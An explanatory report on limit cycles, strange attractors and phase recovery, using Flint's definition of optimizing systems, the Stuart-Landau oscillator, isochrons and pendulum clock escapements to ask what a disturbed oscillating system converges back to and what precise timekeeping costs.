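# Limit cycles and strange attractors as targets of optimization

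## What can a system converge to besides a resting state?

Besides coming to rest, a system can converge to a limit cycle or a strange attractor. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system keeps repeating, as a pendulum clock does. A strange attractor is a finely layered set of states in which the system keeps moving without ever exactly repeating itself. Both ideas come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time under a fixed rule, and both bear on a debate about what it means for a system to optimize. On one account, a system optimizes when it moves from many starting points into a small set of target states and still heads there after a disturbance. The usual examples end at rest, such as a ball stopping at the bottom of a valley or a computer finishing a calculation. Clocks, body rhythms and walking gaits instead converge on a repeating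 motion, and some models of the weather converge on a motion that never repeats. It is unsettled whether such systems optimize and, if they do, what their target would be.

### A ball in a valley

The state of a system is everything one needs to know about it now to work out what it does next. For a ball rolling back and forth in a valley, the state includes both position and velocity, since a ball at the lowest point could be moving left or right, quickly or slowly. The ball's state is therefore a point on a plane, with position along one axis and velocity along the other. This plane is the ball's state space. In general, a state space is the set of all states a system can be in, with one dimension for each quantity that describes the system. As the ball rolls, the point moves along a path called its trajectory. Because the rule that determines how the state changes is fixed, only one trajectory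 runs through each state, so two trajectories can never cross.

Without friction the ball would swing forever, and its trajectory would be a closed loop around the state "at the bottom and not moving". Friction makes each swing a little smaller than the last, so the trajectory spirals in toward that state. The state is an attractor, meaning a set of states (here just one) that a system approaches from a surrounding region and then does not leave. All the starting states that lead there form the attractor's basin of attraction.

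A system can have several attractors. A worked example in Physics LibreTexts' *Bifurcation and Point Attractors* has two valleys, with floors at positions −2 and +2, separated by a ridge that a particle needs 8 units of energy to cross. A particle that starts with more than 8 units swings across both valleys until friction brings its energy below 8, then comes to rest on the floor of whichever valley it is in. Each floor is an attractor with its own basin, and when a particle starts near the boundary between the basins, a tiny difference in its starting state determines which floor it reaches. Heylighen, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, likens this to rain, which runs down to one lake or another depending on which side of a watershed it falls.

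Mathematicians do not agree on a definition of "attractor". *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) traces the word to the 1950s, when it referred only to single points, and credits a 1964 paper by Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert with the first study of attractors containing more than one point. Milnor's own definition requires that a starting state picked at random have a positive chance of being drawn to the attractor, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting states. Many other authors also require stability, meaning that a system which starts close to the attractor stays close. The attractors in clocks and in the best-known chaotic models satisfy Milnor's definition and are also stable, so the disagreement matters little for them.

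### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint uses the same picture to define optimization. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve towards some member of a set of configurations (states, in dynamical systems theory), the target configuration set, whenever it starts within a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also continue "to exhibit this tendency with respect to the same target configuration set" when something perturbs it on the way. A looser definition earlier in the essay adds that the basin is broad, the target set is small and the movement towards it is predictable.

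Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program takes a different route to the same answer, correct to the last digit. Billiard balls also come to rest, but they don't count as an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes the final arrangement. A capped bottle of water doesn't count either. The water stays inside, but it doesn't flow in from a larger set of states, so the target is as big as the basin.

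One of Flint's measures for comparing optimizing systems is robustness, the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without destroying its tendency towards the target, together with the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A ball in a valley tolerates changes to its position and velocity, but it will stop short of the bottom if someone puts a barrier in the way. Adding a robot whose goal is to bring the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with the barrier as well, but it also adds weak points, since a small change to the robot's memory may stop the system working altogether.

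In Flint's sense, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot can be retargeted by altering a few memory registers. No microscopic change will send a rolling ball to a different resting place. A tree lies in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

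No formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, as the research wiki page *Defining optimization* acknowledges, and Flint's definition has drawn objections. It is still a useful starting point here because, as Flint notes, it is close to the idea of a dynamical system with attractors. Any kind of attractor could then be a target.

### Three kinds of attractor

The simplest kind of attractor is a fixed point, a single state that the system stays in once it gets there. A ball at rest on a valley floor is at a fixed point.

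A ticking clock shows the second kind. A spring or a falling weight drives the pendulum, and friction slows it. If someone starts the pendulum with too small a swing, the swing grows, and if they start it with too large a swing, it shrinks. Either way the clock ends up with the same swing, which is a closed loop in state space. This loop is a limit cycle, an isolated loop that nearby trajectories approach. It is isolated because the trajectories around it wind in towards it instead of forming loops of their own. The frictionless ball's loops are nested inside one another, one for every amount of energy, so a push moves the ball to a different loop. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, a course at MIT, explains that the energy supplied on a limit cycle equals the energy lost, averaged over time.

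The standard picture of a strange attractor comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who wanted to know how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) reduces a layer of fluid, warmer below than above, to three quantities: the strength of the overturning motion, the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. The model has two states of steady overturning, one for each direction of turning, and neither is stable at the settings Lorenz chose. He ran the model on a computer for 6,000 steps, starting close to no motion. For about 1,650 steps, the system circled one of the steady states in slowly widening swings. Then it crossed over to circle the other, came back, and kept crossing at irregular intervals, sometimes after one circuit and sometimes after three or more.

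The two spirals attract trajectories, since those that Lorenz started well away from them soon joined them. But two states on the spirals that differ imperceptibly may later develop into very different ones. Rothman explains that trajectories converge toward the attractor while diverging from one another along it. They can keep diverging within a bounded space because the flow repeatedly stretches a bundle of trajectories and folds it back over itself. The folding leaves layers within layers, which give the attractor a fractal dimension, one that is not a whole number. Ruelle's *What Is a Strange Attractor?* traces the name to a proposal about fluid turbulence that he and Floris Takens made.

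Milnor points out that fractal shape and chaotic motion can occur separately, and some authors call an attractor strange if it has either one. This report uses the term only for attractors that have both. A system can also converge to a torus, on which it combines two oscillations and its overall motion may never exactly repeat.

The kinds of attractor a system can have depend on the dimension of its state space. *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, a University of Rhode Island course sheet, lists only fixed points and limit cycles for smooth motion in a plane, and adds the torus and the strange attractor in three dimensions. The restriction arises because trajectories cannot cross. In a plane, paths that spread apart and then fold back would soon run into one another, but in three dimensions one can pass over the other.

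### Why attraction needs dissipation

Friction brought the ball to rest, and every attractor that draws a system in from outside needs friction or some other form of dissipation, the loss of energy from the motion, usually as heat. The reason can be seen by following a whole patch of starting states. In an earlier lecture of the same course, Rothman works this out for a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a velocity. The patch's area grows or shrinks at a fractional rate equal to the sum of two terms: how strongly the angle's rate of change depends on the angle, and how strongly the velocity's rate of change depends on the velocity. Without friction both terms are zero, because the angle's rate of change depends only on the velocity and the velocity's rate of change depends only on the angle. The patch may then bend and stretch as it moves, but its area stays the same.

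Friction adds a term −γ × velocity to the velocity's rate of change, where γ stands for the strength of the friction. The sum is now −γ, and an area that starts at A(0) shrinks as

A(t) = A(0) e^(−γt).

If γ is 0.1 per second, the area halves about every seven seconds. Without friction the area stays constant, so a frictionless system can never carry a broad basin into a small target set. Milnor notes that in a system that preserves volume, an attractor and its basin coincide, apart from a negligible set of states, so the attractor draws in almost no states from outside. Chaos can occur without dissipation, but chaotic attractors require it, as Bradley (2017) notes in lecture slides for the Santa Fe Institute.

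Dissipation alone would bring a system to rest, so one that keeps moving on its attractor also needs a supply of energy. Lorenz showed that if the loss exceeds the supply whenever the energy is high, every trajectory ends up inside a bounded region. In his weather model, volumes inside that region shrink at a constant rate, by a factor of roughly 860,000 per unit of the model's time at the settings he used. In the long run, only a set with no volume remains, and the system still moves on it.

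Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed, which creates a small problem because a clock needs a supply of energy and will run down if sealed in a box. Flint accepts this and suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or considering only what the system does up to some fixed time. With either amendment, a wound clock counts as a system that converges.

### When the target keeps moving

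A ball rolling into a valley converges to a state of rest on the valley floor, but a clock has no such resting state. Flint deals with this in a single remark, which treats a limit cycle as a system that loops stably through states that all belong to the target set. The target is then the whole loop, which the clock reaches and stays on. However, a set of states doesn't specify their order or timing, which are most of what anyone wants from a clock. The difficulty is greater for a strange attractor, because one can predict confidently that the Lorenz model will be somewhere on its two spirals a long time from now, but not where. If convergence has to be predictable, as in Flint's looser wording, then only the system's arrival in the set can satisfy the condition.

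Flint also requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, which rules out the capped bottle. The ball meets this requirement because its target is a single state. The clock's target is a loop, which contains infinitely many states, as many in the mathematical sense as the entire plane around it, so counting states makes the target as large as its basin. The loop has zero area, which makes it vanishingly small compared with the basin, but a single point also has zero area. The Lorenz attractor has zero volume, so volume doesn't distinguish it from a loop or a point. We need a finer measure that separates these cases to say how much a system narrows down its future by converging.

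A ball pushed in a valley with a single lowest point still settles at that point, and the square-root program gives the same digits whether or not someone interfered. Flint does not require a disturbed system to end up exactly where it would have otherwise. A tree that loses some branches grows into a different final shape, but Flint counts it as having reached its target because the new shape also belongs to the target set. By that standard, the Lorenz model recovers from a push when it returns to its spirals, although its later circuits may look nothing like the ones it would have made. A clock also recovers its swing, but if the push set the pendulum back by half a second, the clock will stay half a second behind.

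## What does a system recover after being knocked off a cycle?

A pendulum clock that is pushed returns to its usual swing, but its timing stays shifted. The theory of limit cycles defines recovery of the motion and recovery of the timing separately, and it explains why a system can return to its cycle without ever making up the lost time.

### Returning to the path and returning to the schedule

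Suppose two identical systems run side by side, and one gets a small push at the start. *Tools for Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Shiriaev, 2018), a set of lecture slides, defines stability by how far apart the two can get. The unpushed motion is Lyapunov stable if a small enough push keeps the pushed system as close to it as one likes at every later moment. It is asymptotically stable if the gap also shrinks to zero. Both definitions compare where the two systems are at the same time.

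Orbital stability depends instead on the pushed system's distance from the loop as a whole. A loop is orbitally stable if a slightly pushed system always stays close to some point on it, and asymptotically orbitally stable if the distance to the nearest point also shrinks to zero. The motion of a frictionless pendulum is orbitally stable but not Lyapunov stable. After a slight push that widens its swing, the pendulum stays on a neighbouring loop. But a wider swing takes longer, so it falls further behind an unpushed pendulum with every swing, until the two are at opposite ends.

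The limit cycle of a clock is asymptotically orbitally stable, because nearby trajectories wind in towards it. However, no limit cycle is asymptotically stable in Lyapunov's sense. Suppose a push moves the system a little way forward along the loop. The pushed system and an unpushed copy take the same time to go round, so the gap between them is the same at the start of every lap and cannot shrink to zero. *Estimating Phase from Observed Trajectories Using the Temporal 1-Form* (2022) states that points on the cycle "forever remain apart".

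Most limit cycles have a weaker property called asymptotic phase. For each state in the basin, there is a point on the loop such that a system started at that state and one started at that point end up exactly in step. If a push sets a clock back by half a second, for example, the clock ends up in step with an unpushed clock set half a second slow.

### A worked example

One of the simplest limit cycles belongs to a system whose state consists of a distance r from a central point and an angle θ around it. These change at the rates

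dr/dt = r(1 − r²)

dθ/dt = 1 + b(1 − r²).

The distance r from the centre grows when it is less than 1 and falls when it is greater than 1, so the system approaches the circle r = 1 from anywhere except the centre. On the circle, θ increases by 1 radian per unit of time, so a lap takes 2π (about 6.28) time units. The constant b sets how the turning speed changes off the circle. If b is positive, the system turns faster inside the circle and slower outside it.

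Guckenheimer's *Isochrons and Phaseless Sets* (1975) uses the case b = 0 as a first example. Physicists know the general case as the Stuart-Landau oscillator. Mircheski and Nakao (2026) note in *Physics-informed neural network for model-based global computation of the asymptotic phase* that it is the standard form for a common event in which a resting state loses stability and a small oscillation takes its place.

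The distance r recovers quickly. It follows from the first equation that 1/r² − 1 decays at the constant rate 2:

1/r(t)² − 1 = (1/r(0)² − 1) e^(−2t).

A push that doubles r from 1 to 2 changes 1/r² − 1 from 0 to −0.75. After the time of one lap, 1/r² − 1 is −0.0000026, so r is 1.0000013.

### Return maps and multipliers

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who began the study of limit cycles in the 1880s, found a way to test a loop's stability without tracking the whole motion. He placed a cut across the loop and recorded only where the trajectory crossed it. The Poincaré return map takes each crossing to the next. The loop itself always crosses the cut at the same point, and it attracts nearby trajectories if the map brings their crossings closer to that point.

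In the example, let the cut be the ray θ = 0 and take b = 0, so that every lap lasts exactly 2π. The formula for r then gives the return map:

next r = 1 / √(1 + (1/r² − 1) e^(−4π)).

If a crossing is slightly off the circle, at r = 1 + ε, then 1/r² − 1 is about −2ε, and the next crossing is at about r = 1 + ε e^(−4π). The factor e^(−4π), about 3.5 in a million, is a Floquet multiplier, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks over one lap. The multiplier is the same when b is not 0, although a lap that begins off the circle then lasts slightly more or less than 2π. The difference in time and the speed at which r is changing are both proportional to ε, so the longer or shorter lap shifts the next crossing by an amount proportional to ε², which is negligible compared with ε when the deviation is small.

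A weaker pull brings the multiplier closer to 1. If dr/dt is k r(1 − r²), the multiplier is e^(−4πk), so with k = 0.05 about half of a small deviation remains after each lap. Researchers who study walking estimate the same kind of multiplier from the variation between strides.

The return map is defined on a cut across the loop, so it leaves out pushes along the loop. To include that direction, one runs the system for exactly one period from states all around a chosen point on the loop. A state slightly ahead on the loop returns to where it started, still slightly ahead, because every point of the loop repeats after one period. The multiplier along the loop is therefore 1, whatever the equations. Osinga and Moehlis (2010), in *Continuation-based Computation of Global Isochrons*, call it the trivial multiplier. In a system with n coordinates, the other n − 1 multipliers are those of the return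 map.

The example has multipliers 1 and e^(−4π). Each lap multiplies the area of a small patch of states near the circle by their product. The multiplier along the loop is 1, so dissipation shrinks the patch only across the loop.

The Soviet physicists Aleksandr Andronov and Aleksandr Witt showed that a periodic motion is Lyapunov stable if the remaining n − 1 multipliers all correspond to deviations that die away exponentially. Leontovich-Andronova, in *Andronov-Witt theorem*, reports that they stated this result in 1930 and proved it in 1933. Unlike a frictionless pendulum, a clock given a small push never drifts far from an unpushed clock, although the gap between them does not close.

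### How much time a push costs

The example also shows how large the remaining gap is. The rate of change of ln r, the natural logarithm of r, is dr/dt divided by r, which is 1 − r². The second equation therefore says that

dθ/dt = 1 + b × (rate of change of ln r).

Subtracting b ln r from θ removes the second term and leaves a quantity

φ = θ − b ln r

that increases by exactly 1 per unit of time from any starting state except the centre. On the circle ln r is zero and φ is simply the angle. A system that starts at distance r and angle θ therefore ends up in step with one that starts on the circle at the angle θ − b ln r. This makes φ the asymptotic phase.

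Doubling r without changing θ lowers φ by b ln 2, or about 0.69b. With b = 1, the system falls behind by 0.69 radians, 11% of a lap, so a clock with a one-second cycle would be 0.11 seconds late. The distance r returns to within about a millionth of its old value after one lap, but the clock stays 0.11 seconds late. Halving r puts the system ahead by the same amount.

A slower recovery makes the phase shift larger, because the system spends longer off the circle, where it turns at a different speed. With the weaker pull k r(1 − r²), doubling r changes the phase by −(b/k) ln 2. For k = 0.05 and b = 1, the system falls 13.9 radians behind, or 2.2 laps.

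### Isochrons

States with the same φ all end up in step with one another, and together they form an isochron. In the example, the isochron of phase φ is the curve

θ = φ + b ln r.

If b = 0, each isochron is a straight ray from the centre, and a push directly outwards does not affect the timing. For any other value of b, it is a spiral, and a push that doubles r leaves the timing unchanged only if it also turns the system forward by b ln 2. In general, isochrons have one dimension fewer than the state space, so in a system with three coordinates they are surfaces.

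An isochron is also a particularly good place for Poincaré's cut, because every nearby state returns to it after exactly one period. Guckenheimer treats this property as an equivalent description of an isochron. With b = 1, a system that starts at r = 1/2 on the ray θ = 0 takes 2π − 0.69 time units to cross the ray again, then almost exactly 2π for each later lap. If the cut follows the spiral isochron instead, every lap takes exactly 2π, including the first. When a system has no formula for φ, one can run the system from the state in question and record its position once per period, as described in *The Utility of Phase Models in Studying Neural Synchronization* (2017). The recorded positions approach a point on the loop that has the same phase as the starting state.

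Arthur Winfree, a theoretical biologist, introduced isochrons in 1974 to model his phase-resetting experiments on biological clocks, and asked whether they always exist. Guckenheimer answered the following year that they exist and fill the basin without overlapping if every multiplier except the trivial one has magnitude less than 1. He added that this part of the answer already followed from a known theorem about dynamical systems.

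Without the condition on the multipliers, a system can converge to a loop and never fall into step with any point on it. Suppose the pull towards the circle fades more quickly close to it, so that dr/dt = −(r − 1)³, and the system turns at speed r. The multiplier across the loop is then 1, the same as the multiplier along it. After 10,000 time units, a system that starts at r = 2 is about 0.007 from the circle, but it has turned faster than a system that started on the circle and is about 22 laps ahead of it. Its lead will keep growing without limit.

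### Phase response curves

For a given push, a phase response curve plots the shift in timing against the phase at which the push arrives. For a very small push the shift is the size of the push multiplied by the rate at which φ changes in that direction. If something pushes the example a small distance A to the right, in the direction θ = 0, when its phase is φ, the phase changes by

−A (sin φ + b cos φ).

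With b = 0, a push at the top of the circle delays the system, and a push at the bottom advances it by the same amount. A push at the far left or far right doesn't affect its timing. In the tutorial review *Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators*, Gebrezabher (2025) warns that such approximations hold only for very small pushes.

Lee, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *Phase response to arbitrary perturbations*, worked out the effect of stronger pushes in a similar model by Winfree, whose simplest version also has straight isochrons. A push of size A to the right moves the circle of possible states right by A. If A is 0.5, half the circle's radius, the phase shifts by at most a twelfth of a lap and can still end up at any value. If A is 1.5, the shifted circle no longer surrounds the centre and crosses only some of the isochrons, so the phase after the push is within 42 degrees of zero,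 whatever it was before. Winfree called the weak kind of reset type 1 and the strong kind type 0, after the number of times the new phase goes round the cycle while the old phase goes round once.

Strong pushes can therefore bring systems closer together in phase. Suppose two copies of the example with b = 0 start 180 degrees apart, one at the top of the circle and one at the bottom. If both receive the push of size 1.5, they end up 67 degrees apart and stay that way.

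### States without a phase

When A = 1, a push at the far left of the circle moves the system exactly to the centre. It stays there, so it never returns to the circle and has no phase. The states outside the basin, which have no phase, make up the phaseless set. Every isochron comes arbitrarily close to the centre. If b is not 0, the isochrons also wind around the centre infinitely many times. When b = 1, they make a full turn each time r shrinks by a factor of 535. Two pushes that land near the centre and differ only slightly can therefore lead to any difference in later timing.

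The winding also changes the effect of weaker pushes. Lee and colleagues fixed a starting point on the cycle and varied the direction of the push. With straight isochrons, only pushes longer than the circle's radius could produce every possible phase. In a version of the model with spiral isochrons, a push 0.84 times the radius was enough.

A limit cycle in the plane always has a phaseless set. If every state in the plane had a phase, one could shrink the cycle continuously to a single point. The phase runs through one full lap along the cycle, and because it varies continuously, it would do the same along every smaller loop. The final point would then have every phase at once, which is impossible. Guckenheimer gives the more general result that in an ordinary space of n dimensions, the boundary of the basin has at least n − 2 dimensions. In three dimensions, there is therefore at least a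 curve of states from which the system does not return to its cycle.

Winfree also conjectured that in a typical system every isochron comes arbitrarily close to every point on the boundary of the basin. Guckenheimer illustrates why with a stable loop inside an unstable one. If the two loops have the same period, the isochrons can be straight rays, each running out to a single point on the outer loop. If the periods differ, running the system for one period of the inner loop takes each isochron into itself, while running it for one period of the outer loop returns each point of that loop to its place. Both can be true only if the isochrons wind around infinitely often as they approach the outer loop. Two loops hardly ever have exactly the same period, so the isochrons normally wind this way. Guckenheimer proved the conjecture for typical systems on closed two-dimensional surfaces, and in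 higher dimensions under extra assumptions.

Extreme sensitivity can also occur well inside the basin. Osinga and Moehlis calculated isochrons for a two-variable simplification of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how a nerve cell fires. One variable changes much faster than the other, and the isochrons crowd together in a region of the basin. A system pushed into that region still returns to its cycle, but its timing afterwards is very hard to predict.

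### Measuring phase in practice

Most systems have no formula for φ, so recent research has looked for ways to calculate it or do without it. Mircheski and Nakao train a neural network to satisfy the condition that defines φ, which is that it increases at a constant rate along every trajectory. Training requires the system's equations and the phases on the loop, but no recorded trajectories. On the Stuart-Landau oscillator, where the exact answer is known, the network's error was a fraction of a radian over most of the region tested. The errors were largest near the centre, where the isochrons wind most tightly.

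Matsuki, Kobayashi and Kori (2026), in *An Isochron-Free Framework for Phase Reduction and Coupling Inference*, replace φ with something easier to measure, such as the angle θ. In the example the two differ by b ln r, so θ misstates the phase while the system is off the circle. Tracking θ over whole periods removes most of this error. For two weakly linked Stuart-Landau oscillators, the instantaneous speed of θ departed noticeably from the theory's predictions, but its average over one period agreed with them closely. The method works only if deviations in r die out much faster than the link between the oscillators takes effect.

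Without noise, one can define a system's phase either by cuts to which the system always returns after one period or by which trajectories end up in step, and the two definitions agree. Pérez-Cervera, Lindner and Thomas (2022) explain in *Quantitative comparison of the mean–return-time phase and the stochastic asymptotic phase* that noise breaks this equivalence, so researchers have to choose between different notions of phase.

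### Why the timing stays wrong

Phase describes the motion along the loop, and other coordinates can describe the motion across it. *Reduced Order Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Using Slow Manifolds* (2025) uses isostable coordinates, which decay at a constant exponential rate. In the example, 1/r² − 1 is such a coordinate, and together with φ it determines the state. Between pushes, 1/r² − 1 decays exponentially at rate 2 and φ increases at rate 1, each independently of the other. A push may change both, but the change in 1/r² − 1 dies out while the change in φ remains.

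A system knocked off any limit cycle can return to the cycle without recovering its original timing, because the rule that governs it does not change with time. If a motion is possible, so is the same motion five minutes later, and nothing in the rule moves the system from one to the other. Correcting the timing therefore takes an outside signal that keeps time, such as the daylight that adjusts body clocks. Without one, timing errors build up. If a hundred random pushes each shift the phase independently, by amounts that average zero, the total error is typically ten times that of a single push. Errors in amplitude do not build up this way, because each one fades.

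Whether the system recovers its target after a push thus depends on how the target is defined. If the target is the loop, the system in the example reaches it from every state except the centre. If the target is a timetable, on which the system must be at a given point of the loop at a given time, only the states on a single isochron lead to it. That isochron is a curve with no area, unlike the broad basin in Flint's looser definition, so almost any push knocks the system off the timetable permanently.

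## Why does a clock return to its swing when a satellite does not return to its orbit?

A clock loses energy to friction and gains energy from a weight, a spring or a battery. The two balance at only one size of swing. A satellite above the atmosphere neither loses nor gains energy, so it can circle at any height, and nothing returns it to an orbit it has left.

### Orbits of every size

A satellite on a circular orbit 400 km above the ground completes a lap in about 92 minutes. If its engine adds one metre per second to its speed of 7.7 km per second, the orbit becomes slightly oval and the side opposite the burn rises by about 3.5 km. Each lap now takes 2.2 seconds longer, so the satellite falls another 17 km behind its old schedule each time. The new orbit is as permanent as the old one. The thin air at that height takes some energy away, but this only lowers the satellite, and its operators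 have to fire the engine now and then to keep it up.

Like a satellite, a frictionless pendulum does not return to its original motion after a disturbance. *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks* (Izumida, 2026) calls the pendulum's motion neutrally stable. It passes the bottom of each cycle at the same speed, whatever that speed is, so a deviation neither grows nor shrinks.

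### How a pendulum times its own pushes

The weight in a pendulum clock pulls steadily. In *Self-oscillation* (2011), Jenkins uses that term for a periodic motion whose power source needs no matching rhythm, because the motion itself controls when the source pushes. Heartbeats and bowed violin strings are other examples. In forced resonance, the rhythm comes from outside, as when a loudspeaker makes a glass ring. Andronov, who proved the stability theorem with Witt, coined the term "self-oscillation". According to *Poincare's forgotten conferences on wireless telegraphy* (2014), he wrote in 1928 that stable motions in self-oscillating devices must always correspond to limit cycles.

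A clock's escapement lets the pendulum control its power source. *The thermodynamics of clocks* (Milburn, 2020) describes a common type. The weight pulls on a toothed wheel, and an anchor that rocks with the pendulum blocks the teeth. As the pendulum swings to one side, it moves the anchor out of the way. A tooth slips past and gives the pendulum a small push, and then the other arm of the anchor catches the wheel. The return swing repeats this on the other side. The wheel advances by a fixed step per swing, which moves the hands, and the push always comes at the same point of the motion. In the model in *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes* (2020), the push comes before the top of the swing and speeds the pendulum up.

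Before the pendulum clock, devices such as water clocks and hourglasses relied on a steady flow, which is hard to maintain. Pietzonka (2021), in *Classical Pendulum Clocks Break the Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation*, recounts that Galileo realised a pendulum could do better, since the period of a small swing does not depend on its width. Huygens used this idea to invent the pendulum clock in 1656.

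In Milburn's model, the escapement pushes with a constant force that reverses every half cycle, so the energy it supplies per cycle is proportional to the width of the swing. The energy lost to friction is proportional to the square of the width. A small swing therefore gains more energy than it loses and grows, while a wide swing shrinks, until the two amounts match at a single width.

### Andronov's clock

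Andronov's group studied a simpler model, in which the pendulum gets one push per cycle and every push adds the same amount of kinetic energy. Let v be the speed just after a push, and suppose that friction leaves 90% of it by the end of the cycle. Kinetic energy per unit of mass is half the speed squared, so if each push adds h²/2, then

(v_next)² = (0.9v)² + h² = 0.81v² + h².

The speed is steady when v_next = v. Then 0.19v² = h², and v = h/√0.19, or about 2.29h. Subtracting the steady value V² from both sides gives

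(v_next)² − V² = 0.81(v² − V²),

so the error in the squared speed shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per cycle, however large it is. A pendulum that starts too slowly and one that starts too fast approach the same speed:

| Cycles | Speed, starting at h | Speed, starting at 4h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00h | 4.00h |
| 1 | 1.35h | 3.74h |
| 5 | 1.94h | 3.00h |
| 10 | 2.18h | 2.56h |
| 20 | 2.28h | 2.33h |

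Small errors in speed also shrink to 0.81 of their size each cycle. Friction multiplies them by 0.9, and the push does so again, because a fixed amount of energy adds less speed to a fast pendulum than to a slow one. The return map's multiplier across the loop is therefore 0.81, compared with 1 for the frictionless pendulum.

### The clock that stops

In this equation, even a motionless pendulum gets a push and starts to swing, but a real pendulum has to swing far enough to release the wheel. Suppose that takes a speed of at least h. Below that speed the pendulum gets no push, the rule becomes v_next = 0.9v, and the swing dies away. Rest is then a second attractor with its own basin, so someone has to start a wound clock by hand, and a hard enough knock at the wrong moment can stop it.

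A threshold also appears if the friction is dry, like that between sliding metal parts, and takes away a fixed amount of speed per cycle instead of a fixed fraction. Oliveira and Melo (2014), in *Huygens synchronization of two pendulum clocks*, use this version of Andronov's model. If c is the speed lost per cycle, then

v_next = √((v − c)² + h²),

and the steady speed is h²/(2c) + c/2. A pendulum that starts with a speed below c stops before its next push. If h is smaller than c, there is no steady speed above the threshold, and the clock runs down from any start.

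Oliveira and Melo filmed the pendulum of an ordinary household clock and estimated, in their units, a steady speed of 0.223 and a loss of 0.0023 per cycle. The multiplier in this model is 1 − c/v, here about 0.99, so a small error in the swing takes about 67 cycles, or a minute and a half, to halve. This clock corrects its swing far more slowly than the one in the worked example because it loses so little energy per cycle.

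### Why a good clock still drifts

The escapement restores the size of the swing but takes its timing from the pendulum. If the pendulum is late, the pushes are late too, so nothing corrects the delay.

A swing with a widest angle of θ radians lengthens the period by a fraction θ²/16, so a disturbance that only widens the swing still makes a clock lose time. If a knock widens the swing of a clock with a two-second cycle from 3 to 4 degrees, the next cycle lasts about 0.27 milliseconds too long. If each cycle's delay is then 0.81 times the previous one, as in the example, the delays add up to 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or 1.4 milliseconds. After 40 seconds the swing is almost back to normal, but the clock remains 1.4 milliseconds late.

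Many small disturbances add up to a random walk. Pearson, Guryanova and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the thermodynamic cost of timekeeping*, define the accuracy N of a clock as

N = (average time between ticks / standard deviation of that time)².

If the errors of successive ticks are independent, N is also the number of ticks before the typical accumulated error reaches one tick. A clock that ticks once a second with a random error of one millisecond has an accuracy of a million. It is typically off by 0.29 seconds after a day and by one second after 11.6 days. A clock that runs at slightly the wrong rate drifts faster, because its error grows in proportion to time. Oliveira and Melo calculate that a difference of 0.4 milliseconds between the periods of two similar clocks puts them 24.6 seconds apart after a day.

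Oliveira and Melo also mounted two clocks on an aluminium rail fixed to a wall, so that the sound of each clock's push travelled along the rail and nudged the other. The pendulums settled about half a cycle apart, as Huygens had observed in the seventeenth century. When a door slammed or a lift stopped nearby, the clocks sometimes lost this alignment, and the faster one gained one or sometimes two whole cycles before they locked together again. The rail restored the clocks' timing relative to each other but could not correct their shared drift from the time of day.

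### What precision costs

Some random errors are unavoidable, because anything that causes friction also jostles the pendulum. Milburn finds that this thermal noise makes the phase wander, though more slowly when the swing is wider, and that the effect is negligible for ordinary pendulum clocks. Thermal noise is the main problem for a clock the size of a molecule.

Barato and Seifert (2016), in *Cost and Precision of Brownian Clocks*, model such a clock as a protein that steps round a ring of states and counts one tick per full turn. Thermal jostling sometimes makes it step backwards, and a constant chemical force drives it forwards on average. If the clock uses energy C to measure a length of time with relative uncertainty ε, then

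Cε² ≥ 2kT,

where kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, is the scale of thermal energy. Halving the uncertainty therefore quadruples the minimum cost. Measuring an hour to within 1% takes at least 20,000 kT, about what a cell gets from 1,000 molecules of its fuel, ATP. Whether the clock ticks every second or every minute makes no difference.

The bound also limits N. After n ticks, ε² is 1/(nN), and the energy used is n times the energy per tick. It follows that

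N ≤ Σ/2,

where Σ is the entropy produced per tick, which here is the heat released divided by kT. A 5 kg weight that falls 1.5 m in eight days gives off about 0.1 millijoules a second, or 2.6 × 10¹⁶ kT. At one tick a second, the bound would allow such a clock to run for some 400 million years before it was off by a second, so it is not what makes household clocks inaccurate.

Pearson and colleagues measured how a clock's accuracy depends on the entropy it produces, using a membrane 50 nanometres thick that they shook with random electrical noise. It vibrated about 74,500 times a second, and each vibration counted as a tick. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the entropy per tick, then began to level off under strong shaking. It was about a tenth of the maximum that their theory allows for this kind of clock. They counted only the entropy in the signal that carried the ticks, not the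 entropy their instruments produced. In *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*, Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of reading out a clock made of single charges hopping between two tiny semiconductor traps. The readout produced about a billion times more entropy than the ticking itself. With a full record of the hops, they could estimate elapsed time even when no voltage drove the clock.

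Barato and Seifert's bound requires a constant driving force. They found that a molecular clock driven by a regular outside rhythm can be arbitrarily precise while dissipating almost no energy. But Pietzonka notes that the bound holds again once one includes the energy dissipated in generating the rhythm.

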